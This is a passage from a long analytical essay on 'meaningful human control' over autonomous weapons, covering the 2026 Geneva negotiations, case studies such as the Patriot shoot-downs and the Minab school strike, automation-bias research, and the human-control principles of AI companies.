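The draft's verbs show that states were ready to promise less on human control than on prohibited weapons and attacks. Three paragraphs beginning "It is prohibited" cover weapons that nobody could use lawfully, weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and attacks on civilians. In a fourth, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that would break the law however they were used. But context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure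 that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, and states "should ensure" it through a list of measures. A government cannot really breach "is needed", which describes how armies come to obey other rules. Human judgement and control appears again later in the draft, among steps that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". A defence lawyer could cite those words to argue that human control is good practice rather than a legal duty.

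The remaining provision closest to the 2024 ban is the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, which covers some of the same cases. Under a ban on weapons without human control, a critic could ask the government to defend the relation between the operator and the machine. The December text instead requires the critic to show that no one could foresee and contain the effects of a particular use, and the armed forces concerned hold most of the evidence for that.

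The measures were more specific than anything Article 36 proposed in 2013. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the system may undertake on its own. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The fifth measure confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The negotiating text now reflected Article 36's 2016 argument that control shrinks as area and duration grow.

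### An argument over word order

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the Group's final report on 7 July 2026. It dropped "context-appropriate" from the main sentence and moved context to its own paragraph. That sentence, in paragraph 36, stated that human judgement and control are necessary to uphold international law, and the draft made clear that this did not mean constant direct control by a person. When the Group met on 31 August, the chair further suggested changing the order to "control and human judgement" and adding that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will comply with the law.

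The change moved the adjective "human" so that it stood only in front of "judgement", and delegations spent hours debating what that implied. The UN's automatic transcript of one afternoon's discussion, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows how much they disagreed.

Israel supported the new word order. Its delegate objected that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, could be taken to mean that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement when they design a system, set its parameters, plan a mission and activate it, without supervising every stage. Britain also supported the change. It argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon within the law, and that the law requires people to exercise judgement, which armed forces then put into effect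 through measures applied to the weapon and its use. A software limit that keeps a drone inside a set area would count as control in this sense, even though no person exercises it at the time.

Pakistan thought this was the danger. Only people can set the boundaries, limit the duration, choose the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. Its delegate argued that if a text attaches "human" only to judgement, a reader could conclude that a machine can control itself. Pakistan also wanted judgement to come first because judgement establishes what the law requires and control then makes it effective, a point it shared with the African group.

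Norway called the inversion a major concession. Its delegate said that autonomous technology lets armies hand over more and more tasks that people used to perform, and that the words "human control" keep attention on people's central role in the use of force, their duty to apply the law to the facts, and their ability to make the weapon comply with the result. Norway was still willing to accept the inversion if the surrounding paragraphs preserved these points.

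The second sentence of the chair's proposal mattered more than the order of the nouns. Norway and Pakistan both feared that a commander could satisfy it with a single determination before launch. Norway cited the duty of constant care in the 1977 protocol, which can oblige an attacker to reconsider when circumstances change. Pakistan objected to the proviso itself. If people exercise control "provided" they have determined that the use is lawful, a good-faith determination may satisfy the whole requirement, even if they could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander can be careful and still have no means of stopping the weapon.

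Ireland proposed a way around this. Its version allowed control to be indirect and not constant, but required that people remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. Pakistan preferred this version. Norway proposed adding that people may exercise control at different stages of a system's life, and must be able to act on a new judgement when changing circumstances require one.

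Singapore's delegate raised the case of air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. In Singapore's view, a requirement that applies throughout the operation therefore contradicts the idea of autonomy and cannot be put into practice. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which its users cannot call it back, and suggested cutting the words about the whole operation. It also said that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence might be able to abort an attack later than a person could. Norway replied that Singapore had misread the proposal, which required only that when the law calls for a judgement, people can apply the outcome to the system at that moment. This answers the air-defence objection reasonably well, although the Irish wording did not make that reading obvious.

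The Red Cross avoided the dispute about order by asking what people should control. Its delegate argued that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means anticipating, directing and limiting them, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. This comes close to Article 36's original focus on the individual attack. It also meets the British objection, since a limit built into the machine can help to control effects. In return, the Red Cross insisted that the measures in paragraph 38 were a minimum. It pointed out that they set no maximum area or time and required users only to be able to do certain things, not always to do them, so any further softening would make the measures meaningless.

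Governments that agreed on the wording did not necessarily agree on the substance. China wanted "human judgement and control" restored and treated human control as the core of the provision, which put it on the campaigners' side of the argument over order. But in the same speech it asked the chair to remove the limits on scale, duration and geographical scope from the list of measures and keep only the one on types of target. Denmark could accept the inversion and thought Ireland's version promising, but welcomed the chair's deletion of the limit on the number of engagements. Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross wanted that limit restored. Norway argued that if a system must seek fresh authorisation after a given number of strikes, its results are more likely to stay in line with what the commander intended.

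Governments also disagreed about whether the listed measures should be mandatory. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. Israel regarded the measures as examples that might help in some circumstances, and proposed adding "where appropriate". Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The chair had written an opening line that made them neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called clever. Pakistan accepted the line, arguing that if the Group could not make the measures compulsory, it should at least not make them voluntary.

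### What the Group adopted

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because treaties use it, and that "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He found no verb that every delegation would accept, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland regarded the remaining text as the minimum basis for going further and warned against weakening it any more, while South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood.

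After the paragraph on manufacture was removed, the paragraphs on lawful use and human control moved up from 35–38 to 34–37. At the United States' suggestion, the chair rewrote the first of them to match the convention's preamble, which refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. He said the measure limiting the scale of an operation essentially used the language of the Group's 2023 report, which had listed limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch. Delegations negotiated the control paragraphs informally that evening. By Friday the numbering had changed again. Turkey cited the measure on changes to mission parameters as 36D and legal reviews as paragraph 37, which suggests that another paragraph had been removed or merged with the one next to it.

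Turkey stated a reservation shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript. It would join the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" set no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not call for constant direct human control. It read each "must" in the report as referring to obligations that a given state already had, citing paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as examples. It did not cite paragraphs 35 and 36, which contained the text on control and the measures, but it did not present the list as complete. Turkey also said that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing after a meeting's official end. The delegations reconvened at 7:30 p.m. and adopted the report by consensus.

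The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records how in den Bosch described the result a week later to a preparatory meeting for the review conference. He listed prohibitions and regulations under humanitarian law, an agreed characterisation of the weapons, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility. He also listed a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, with a specification of how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) broadly confirms this account. It welcomed the statement that compliance requires human control and judgement, and the restrictions on systems that cannot comply. The 2024 ban had not been restored. Human Rights Watch reported no restriction on systems that lack human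 control, though such a restriction would have been a great success for the organisation.

Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of drafting, and that the Group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report and called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said states should decide the forms and methods of that control.

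Even the agreed description of the weapons is loose in places. Paragraph 25 covers any combination of weapons and components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without a human operating it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, Aurel Sari called the formula a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required the components to form an integrated whole. The new one requires only that they operate together, so a sensor that occasionally feeds data to a weapon might count as part of it. States might then have to include the sensor in their legal reviews. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

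### Two weapons against five texts

Two hypothetical weapons make the differences between the wordings easier to judge. One is a ship's gun that, once the crew has switched it to automatic, fires within seconds at anything approaching at missile speed. The other is a munition that an infantry unit launches over a town, where it circles for six hours and dives on the first object that matches its stored profile of a tank.

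Both weapons could fall within paragraph 25. The chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, so the gun counts if it could bring down an aircraft with people on board. He also recorded that a system can still fit the description when it has been given a class of targets. If the unit itself had picked out one particular formation of tanks, the case might be different.

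Under Article 36's 2013 standard, the gun probably passes. The crew know the sea around them, know what the gun fires at and why, decide to switch it on, and answer for the result. If they leave it on for a week in a busy strait, it is doubtful whether the gun still passes, because they no longer know what is around them. The munition fails because, although somebody takes a positive action at launch and is accountable afterwards, nobody knows which object it has chosen or who is standing beside it. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes this as the usual situation, in which users probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

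The November 2024 draft would have made a weapon's legality depend on the adjective. Hardly any government would have called the crew's control of the gun inappropriate to its context. The unit's government could have argued that a target profile, a time limit and a chosen town amounted to appropriate control of the munition, and other governments could have replied that they did not and that the weapon was therefore banned. The governments might never have settled that dispute over legality.

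The December 2025 measures suit the gun, which has a defended area, a narrow class of targets and an off switch. They also suit the munition surprisingly well. It flies for at most six hours, the town sets its perimeter, its targets are tanks and therefore military objects, its single warhead limits it to one engagement, and a fuse can destroy it when its time is up. A planner could comply with every measure, and in the fifth hour the munition could still dive on a tank that had stopped next to a queue outside a clinic. The prohibition on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit might cover this attack, but only if "effects" includes harm to people who happen to be nearby. It would not apply if the word means only the warhead's blast, which the unit knows exactly.

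Under the chair's proposal of September 2026, the unit's commander would have had to determine, from the anticipated effects, that using the munition would be lawful. Norway and Pakistan worried that this could be read to mean a conscientious estimate at launch would be enough. The Irish version distinguishes the two weapons most clearly, because it would require the unit to have some means of acting on a changed judgement, such as a radio link to call off the munition. Without one, the munition would not meet the requirement. On Norway's interpretation the gun would still meet it, because the crew make the judgement the law requires when they turn the gun on and can turn it off again.

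The adopted report does not change how the gun is judged. For the munition, control and human judgement are necessary, but each government decides whether a launch decision provides them. Two states that joined the consensus could disagree about the same munition in the same town, each with some support in the text and in the statements made around it.

### How much did the campaigners lose?

The advocates arguably lost very little. The December 2025 text contains all four elements of Article 36's 2016 paper in some form, through testing in realistic conditions, training, understandable interfaces, limits on duration and area, deactivation and a responsible chain of command. "Judgement" is arguably an improvement, since the law requires commanders to judge, and the negotiators put the substance in a list that engineers and staff officers can use. In Human Rights Watch's view, the content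 of the concept matters more than its name. In its September 2026 statement, it treated many of the chair's revisions as fine-tuning and asked the Group to keep the measures and attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

On this view, the campaign gave up an adjective to get a consensus that included Russia, China, the United States and Israel. In 2014 most of the major military powers were unwilling even to mention human control. By September 2026 they had joined a text that makes human control and judgement a condition of obeying the law. That is a higher level of adoption than any speech or national policy.

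But the content matters only if somebody has to apply it. Several governments declared that they regarded the measures as examples, and the chair's opening line allowed them to. The limits also have no numbers. That may be unavoidable, since the right duration differs between sea and town, but a planner can satisfy the list with almost any weapon, as the six-hour munition shows. Article 36 asked for control "over individual attacks", but the September drafts asked for control with regard to autonomous weapons, a phrase broad enough to cover decisions made in a design office years earlier. Israel's suggested amendments were consistent with that reading.

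Turkey's claim that no new standard arises is less damaging than it sounds, because the Red Cross also told the Group that control over effects was no new rule. The disagreement is over what existing law already requires. The Red Cross holds that it obliges users to anticipate and limit the effects of each specific attack, which would mean the report spells out a demanding duty. Israel holds that the law is concerned with a lawful outcome and does not prescribe how people reach it. The report refers back to existing law at every important point, so it does not settle the disagreement. Ukraine had suggested that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but warned delegations to adopt it knowing that some actors could use the gap against the spirit of the law.

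The reply seems to me stronger than the argument it answers on current law, but weaker on any future treaty. The campaigners got their subject and most of their content onto an agreed list, which will probably be the starting point for the next draft. They did not get a binding rule against using weapons without human control, which was the purpose of the phrase in 2013.

### Votes in New York and a mandate in Geneva

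Support looks different in the General Assembly. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. A second resolution in 2024 received 161 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots, and a third in 2025 received 156. These majorities are large, if slightly smaller each year, but they measure agreement that governments should keep talking and finish their work. The 2024 resolution urged states to complete the Group's mandate, preferably before the end of 2025, and the Secretary-General repeated his call for a binding instrument by 2026.

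Fewer states supported negotiating a treaty, but their number rose quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 4 September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A few days later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, which is a majority of its members. The campaigners' count of 98 in November also included states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

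The review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, worked by consensus, so none of these majorities could bind it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the attempt to win a mandate for a binding protocol (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the technology. The parties gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument, and will decide its legal status only when the draft is finished.

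Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" and the most that consensus allowed. Stop Killer Robots criticised it as a diluted mandate that delays a prohibition on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The group had wanted willing states to begin negotiating that prohibition without waiting for the rest. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

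## Has the phrase changed how weapons are designed and used?

Automatic air defences, like the ship's gun, are supposed to be the easy case for human control, and they would satisfy most of the wordings that delegates debated in Geneva. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, the political scientists Bode and Watts (2021) examined how much control crews have in practice. They catalogued the automatic functions of 28 air-defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 armed forces use. They then studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft.

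One of the four was the Patriot, an American missile battery. Its software sorts radar targets into aircraft and several kinds of missile, using features such as flight path and point of origin. In semi-automatic mode, the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, once they have set the battery to "ready", it can fire unless they veto the launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 in two of their eleven engagements, killing three crew members.

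The British inquiry found that the software had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide instead of the known threat in Iraq. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification query, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and the officer who made the decision was 22 and fresh out of training. The army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but it kept promising a technical fix and did not warn the operators. Someone took a positive action and someone was answerable for it, as Article 36 would require, but the crew lacked information that might have made them doubt the system's identification.

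Bode and Watts conclude that automation leaves operators with a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex. Operators watch a machine do the work and have to spot the rare moment when it is wrong, with seconds to act and little practice at doing the job themselves. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors. States keep using such systems and seldom discuss these limits, so Bode and Watts think that continued use is setting a lower standard of acceptable control while diplomats are still negotiating.

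The researchers chose the four systems because those systems had failed, so the study cannot show how often this happens. They also favour a treaty, and published the study with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. But much of their evidence on the Patriot comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for years. They do not claim that operators always trust the machine too much. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* disregarded correct data from their own system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

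The Patriot is also a rare chance to see what a phrase does once it is binding. Since 1987, American law has forbidden systems of this kind to use lethal force "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined an "affirmative human decision". Hawley judged that the law had barely affected how the army develops or operates air defences, and that "a warm body" at the control station was enough to comply. The 2003 accidents had more effect, because Patriot crews afterwards needed specific authorisation from the air force before firing. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so this requirement in effect took the battery out of the fight.

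### Control before the trigger

Bode and Watts concentrate on the moment of firing. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military targeting, thinks this is the wrong focus. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, she compared "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and similar labels. She found that their specifications differed mostly in minor details and that all of them tended to lead to a narrow discussion of one person and one weapon.

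Armies divide the work of a strike among many people. Under NATO doctrine a planned strike goes through six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results, and the mission itself is the fifth. Intelligence staff find a building, analysts estimate the harm to civilians, lawyers check the plan and a commander approves it. A pilot then releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, at coordinates that someone else supplied, and may know less about the target than anyone else involved.

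In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof argues that many people share control during planning and that it cannot rest with a single operator's decision. She considers meaningful human control "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing what people do.

This gives some support to Israel's position in the 2026 talks that people can exercise judgement long before a weapon fires. That position is also closer to Article 36's than it first appears. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of Richard Moyes's later co-authors on the concept writes that Moyes's earliest version never required physical control of the weapon, and that human control means the whole set of structures people build to manage war. It is still disputed whether the planning has to concern a particular attack. In the kind of strike Ekelhof describes, it does, because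 the staff have studied the building. When a munition circles a town for six hours looking for tanks, nobody has studied the object it will hit.

### Turning the phrase into a test

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to give engineers something they could design for. They borrowed from a theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do if the process behind their decisions responds to reasons and is their own. By treating a weapon as part of such a process, they derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

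Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Because a single correct response could be luck, the system must also be one that would have responded correctly if the facts had been different. Suppose an officer uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target. If children are there, the system must report them, and it must also be true that it would have reported none if there had been none.

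One example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It had actually learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing it only on similar photographs would not have revealed the flaw.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The understanding and the acceptance of responsibility can easily end up with different people. The programmers may know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. In that case, no one meets both requirements.

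The Patriot missile system used in 2003 arguably fails on both counts. Its software responded to a flight profile that a friendly jet could share with a missile, and the people who knew about the misclassifications were not the ones who had to decide.

Campaigners may dislike some implications of the two conditions. The conditions don't require anyone to approve each shot if people made good enough decisions earlier. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can also satisfy both, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acting well.

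They do not think following today's targeting procedures is enough, either. A general would have to judge whether the weapon could comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy might hack it and whether the staff could switch it off in time, and a procedure does not guarantee that a busy general can do so. The word "relevant" raises a more serious difficulty, because somebody has to decide whose reasons count. Governments that disagree about the law will therefore also disagree about whether a given weapon passes.

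An engineering team at the same university, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties from the two conditions:

- Designers state explicitly in which situations the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within them.
- The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the task and of each other.
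- Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system can justify.
- Each action of the AI links to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The paper applies these properties to automated cars and hiring software, not to weapons. The car in its example can normally finish a trip alone, but the driver must stay alert throughout, and the car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. Patriot operators were in much the same position, and the third property counts against both designs.

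More recently, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns the phrase into a score. It gives a weight of 0.30 to whether people can override the system, 0.25 each to how well the state understands the system and how well it can predict it, and 0.10 each to the time available to intervene and the ability to audit decisions afterwards. The weights are only illustrative, and the paper reports finding no published survey of experts to base them on. Under these weights, a system that left its operators no time to intervene would lose only a tenth of the available score as a result, although shortage of time was central to the Patriot and Iranian cases. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would instead replace "control" with "command", on the ground that "control" sets human oversight against the benefits of autonomy.

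It is unclear whether any armed force applies tracking, tracing or the four properties when it buys weapons or reviews their legality. The official duties that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists are more general, such as the Pentagon's rule on human judgement and the treaty obligation to review new weapons, neither of which includes a way to measure control.

The British army has shown how it may build legal checks into AI-assisted targeting. In an exercise in Estonia, software identified targets and passed them to another system for legal review, an estimate of collateral damage and the choice of weapon, according to an account quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians*. Such a review can establish whether a strike is lawful, but not whether the reviewer was able to disagree with the software.

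### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

All of these schemes rely on somebody noticing when the system is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, makes that harder. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author in 2015, studied this with Lauren Kahn in a 2022 experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an AI then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

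People who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer when an AI advised them. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people defer to it more than they would with none.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by eye. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of those rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. Among only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets changed their answer more often when the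 adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when the adviser was still undergoing tests (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that distrust of algorithms is more common than excessive trust. That figure looks doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. So it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it isn't showing distrust. The result on wrong advice is more reliable, because it counts only people who changed their answer to the wrong one.

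It is hard to judge how far this carries over to war. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited. They got 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public, although the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The experiment could not measure failures to act when a system gives no warning. Its advisers were also wrong half the time, which an army would be unlikely to accept in a real system. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate, so better targeting software could leave operators less able to catch its remaining mistakes.

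Governments have taken up the idea of automation bias without any campaign to promote it. The rolling text of May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it, and the American-led political declaration of 2023 calls for training against it.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Most of what is known about AI in current wars concerns software that recommends targets to people. This software is largely outside the scope of the Geneva talks, but it raises the same question about control.

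Kahn and colleagues describe how Ukrainian forces use programs such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine sensor data and suggest what to do with it. The Ukrainian defence ministry has announced that Delta is used at all levels of the armed forces. The Australian Army Research Centre considers the war the most operationally significant evidence on uncrewed systems in the history of modern warfare. There is much less evidence on machines that pick their own targets. Kunertova, in a paper for King's College London, described AI-powered drones as still experimental. Jamming nevertheless gives both sides a reason to build drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link.

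Kahn and colleagues report that Israel has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and to search databases of suspected combatants. Accounts differ on how closely officers checked the recommendations. Early press reports, which relied on unnamed Israeli officers, described operators approving Lavender's targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably wrong, citing later *Washington Post* reporting that the results reflected the confidence levels human commanders had chosen to accept.

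If they are right, people did exercise control, by setting a threshold that applied to a great many strikes. Ekelhof describes this kind of control, and it satisfies much of the tracking condition because the software did what commanders wanted. This would also mean that human control does not necessarily reduce civilian deaths. Article 36's requirement would still be hard to meet, because someone who sets a threshold has not considered each individual attack.

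The Iran war has produced the most serious case. On the war's opening day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

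The evidence for AI's role is weaker. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, reported that Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, had recommended the school as a target. The same officials described outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, blames only AI in its headline but goes on to describe a series of failures, including cuts to the office responsible for protecting civilians.

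Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, also said that planners had to reassess and approve more than a thousand possible targets within days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Maven makes that pace possible. In tests before the war, twenty people using it performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This leaves far fewer people to notice that a building has become a school.

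David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. He may well be right. A Tomahawk flies to a target people have given it, so the strike had a positive human action and a chain of command. If Bloomberg's sources are accurate, the strike lacked adequate information about the target, which was the first thing Article 36 asked for in 2013. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

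### Restraint that leaves no record

Supporters of the phrase can reply that it may have kept some weapons from being built and changed the design of others, through decisions that seldom leave a public record and are hard to detect by studying accidents and wars. An official who expects trouble at the United Nations may never propose a drone that hunts people without supervision, and an engineer may add a way to abort an attack because foreign buyers will ask for one.

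Petraeus's remark offers slight support for this. Finnemore and Sikkink treat a state's justifications as a sign that a norm exists, and he evidently thought it mattered that a person had decided. But having a person make the final call is the weakest possible reading of the phrase, and the Pentagon had its own rule about human judgement before Article 36 coined the phrase.

Other causes could explain any restraint. An article for West Point's Modern War Institute argues that the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather the information that Article 36 asks for, so an army that gathers it may just be obeying older rules. Commanders also have their own reasons to keep people involved, including the fear of shooting down their own aircraft.

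Some kinds of evidence could distinguish between these explanations. The most direct would be a legal review that rejected or altered a weapon because people had too little control over it, but states rarely publish their reviews. Procurement documents from before and after 2013 might show new limits on how long a weapon can operate, over what area, or how many attacks it can make. This evidence would be stronger if the drafting notes mentioned the talks in Geneva. Researchers could also check whether countries that endorsed the phrase early bought weapons with tighter limits than similar countries did.

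For AI-assisted targeting, the most useful records would show how long operators spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one. If operators spent only a few seconds on each target and rejected almost none, that would suggest control in name only, unless the software was almost never wrong. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab may contain such information about one strike. American lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not published them in late October.

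## What have AI companies and arms makers done with the idea of human control?

Private companies build much of the software that armies use to find targets, and some have published their own rules about which decisions people must make. But the industry began by appealing to governments.

### Two open letters

In an open letter released at a conference in Argentina on 28 July 2015, AI and robotics researchers called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The campaign's copy of the letter lists 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in the field, citing the Future of Life Institute (2015), which hosts the letter. Article 36 welcomed the letter in *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned* and named Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories.

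The researchers took their standard from Article 36, but their definition, weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", came almost word for word from the Pentagon's directive 3000.09. They narrowed the standard by limiting it to "offensive" weapons, which left out defensive systems such as the ship's gun, and by not mentioning individual attacks. Article 36's commentary, *Need for meaningful human control over weapons highlighted by AI experts*, restored the reference to individual attacks, asking for legal and moral reasoning by people "for each individual attack". The researchers were more worried about an arms race, and they made no promises about their own work.

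Two years later, 116 founders and executives of robotics and AI companies wrote to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). Musk signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The signatories welcomed the new Group of Governmental Experts, offered it technical advice and asked states to prevent an arms race and protect civilians. They did not mention human control. Fortune (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release, which called for a ban. Human Rights Watch (2017), as the campaign's coordinator, still drew diplomats' attention to the letter at a German event and described the weapons at issue as ones that would attack "without human control".

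### Google's principles

Google was the first large AI company to adopt its own rule on the subject, and it did so under pressure from its staff. In 2017 it joined Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the targeting system described above, to help analysts pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 Pichai published a set of AI principles.

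Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. A separate principle, which sounds like the campaign's language, placed all its AI under "appropriate human direction and control". Google had no need to say how people should control weapons in particular, because it had promised not to build them.

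In February 2025 Google dropped its list of forbidden AI applications, which had included weapons. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, announced the change with his colleague James Manyika, and they argued that democracies should lead in AI. The new principles call for "appropriate human oversight" to keep the technology in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law. That general sentence was the only remaining part of the document that bore on human control of weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

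### Anthropic's refusal

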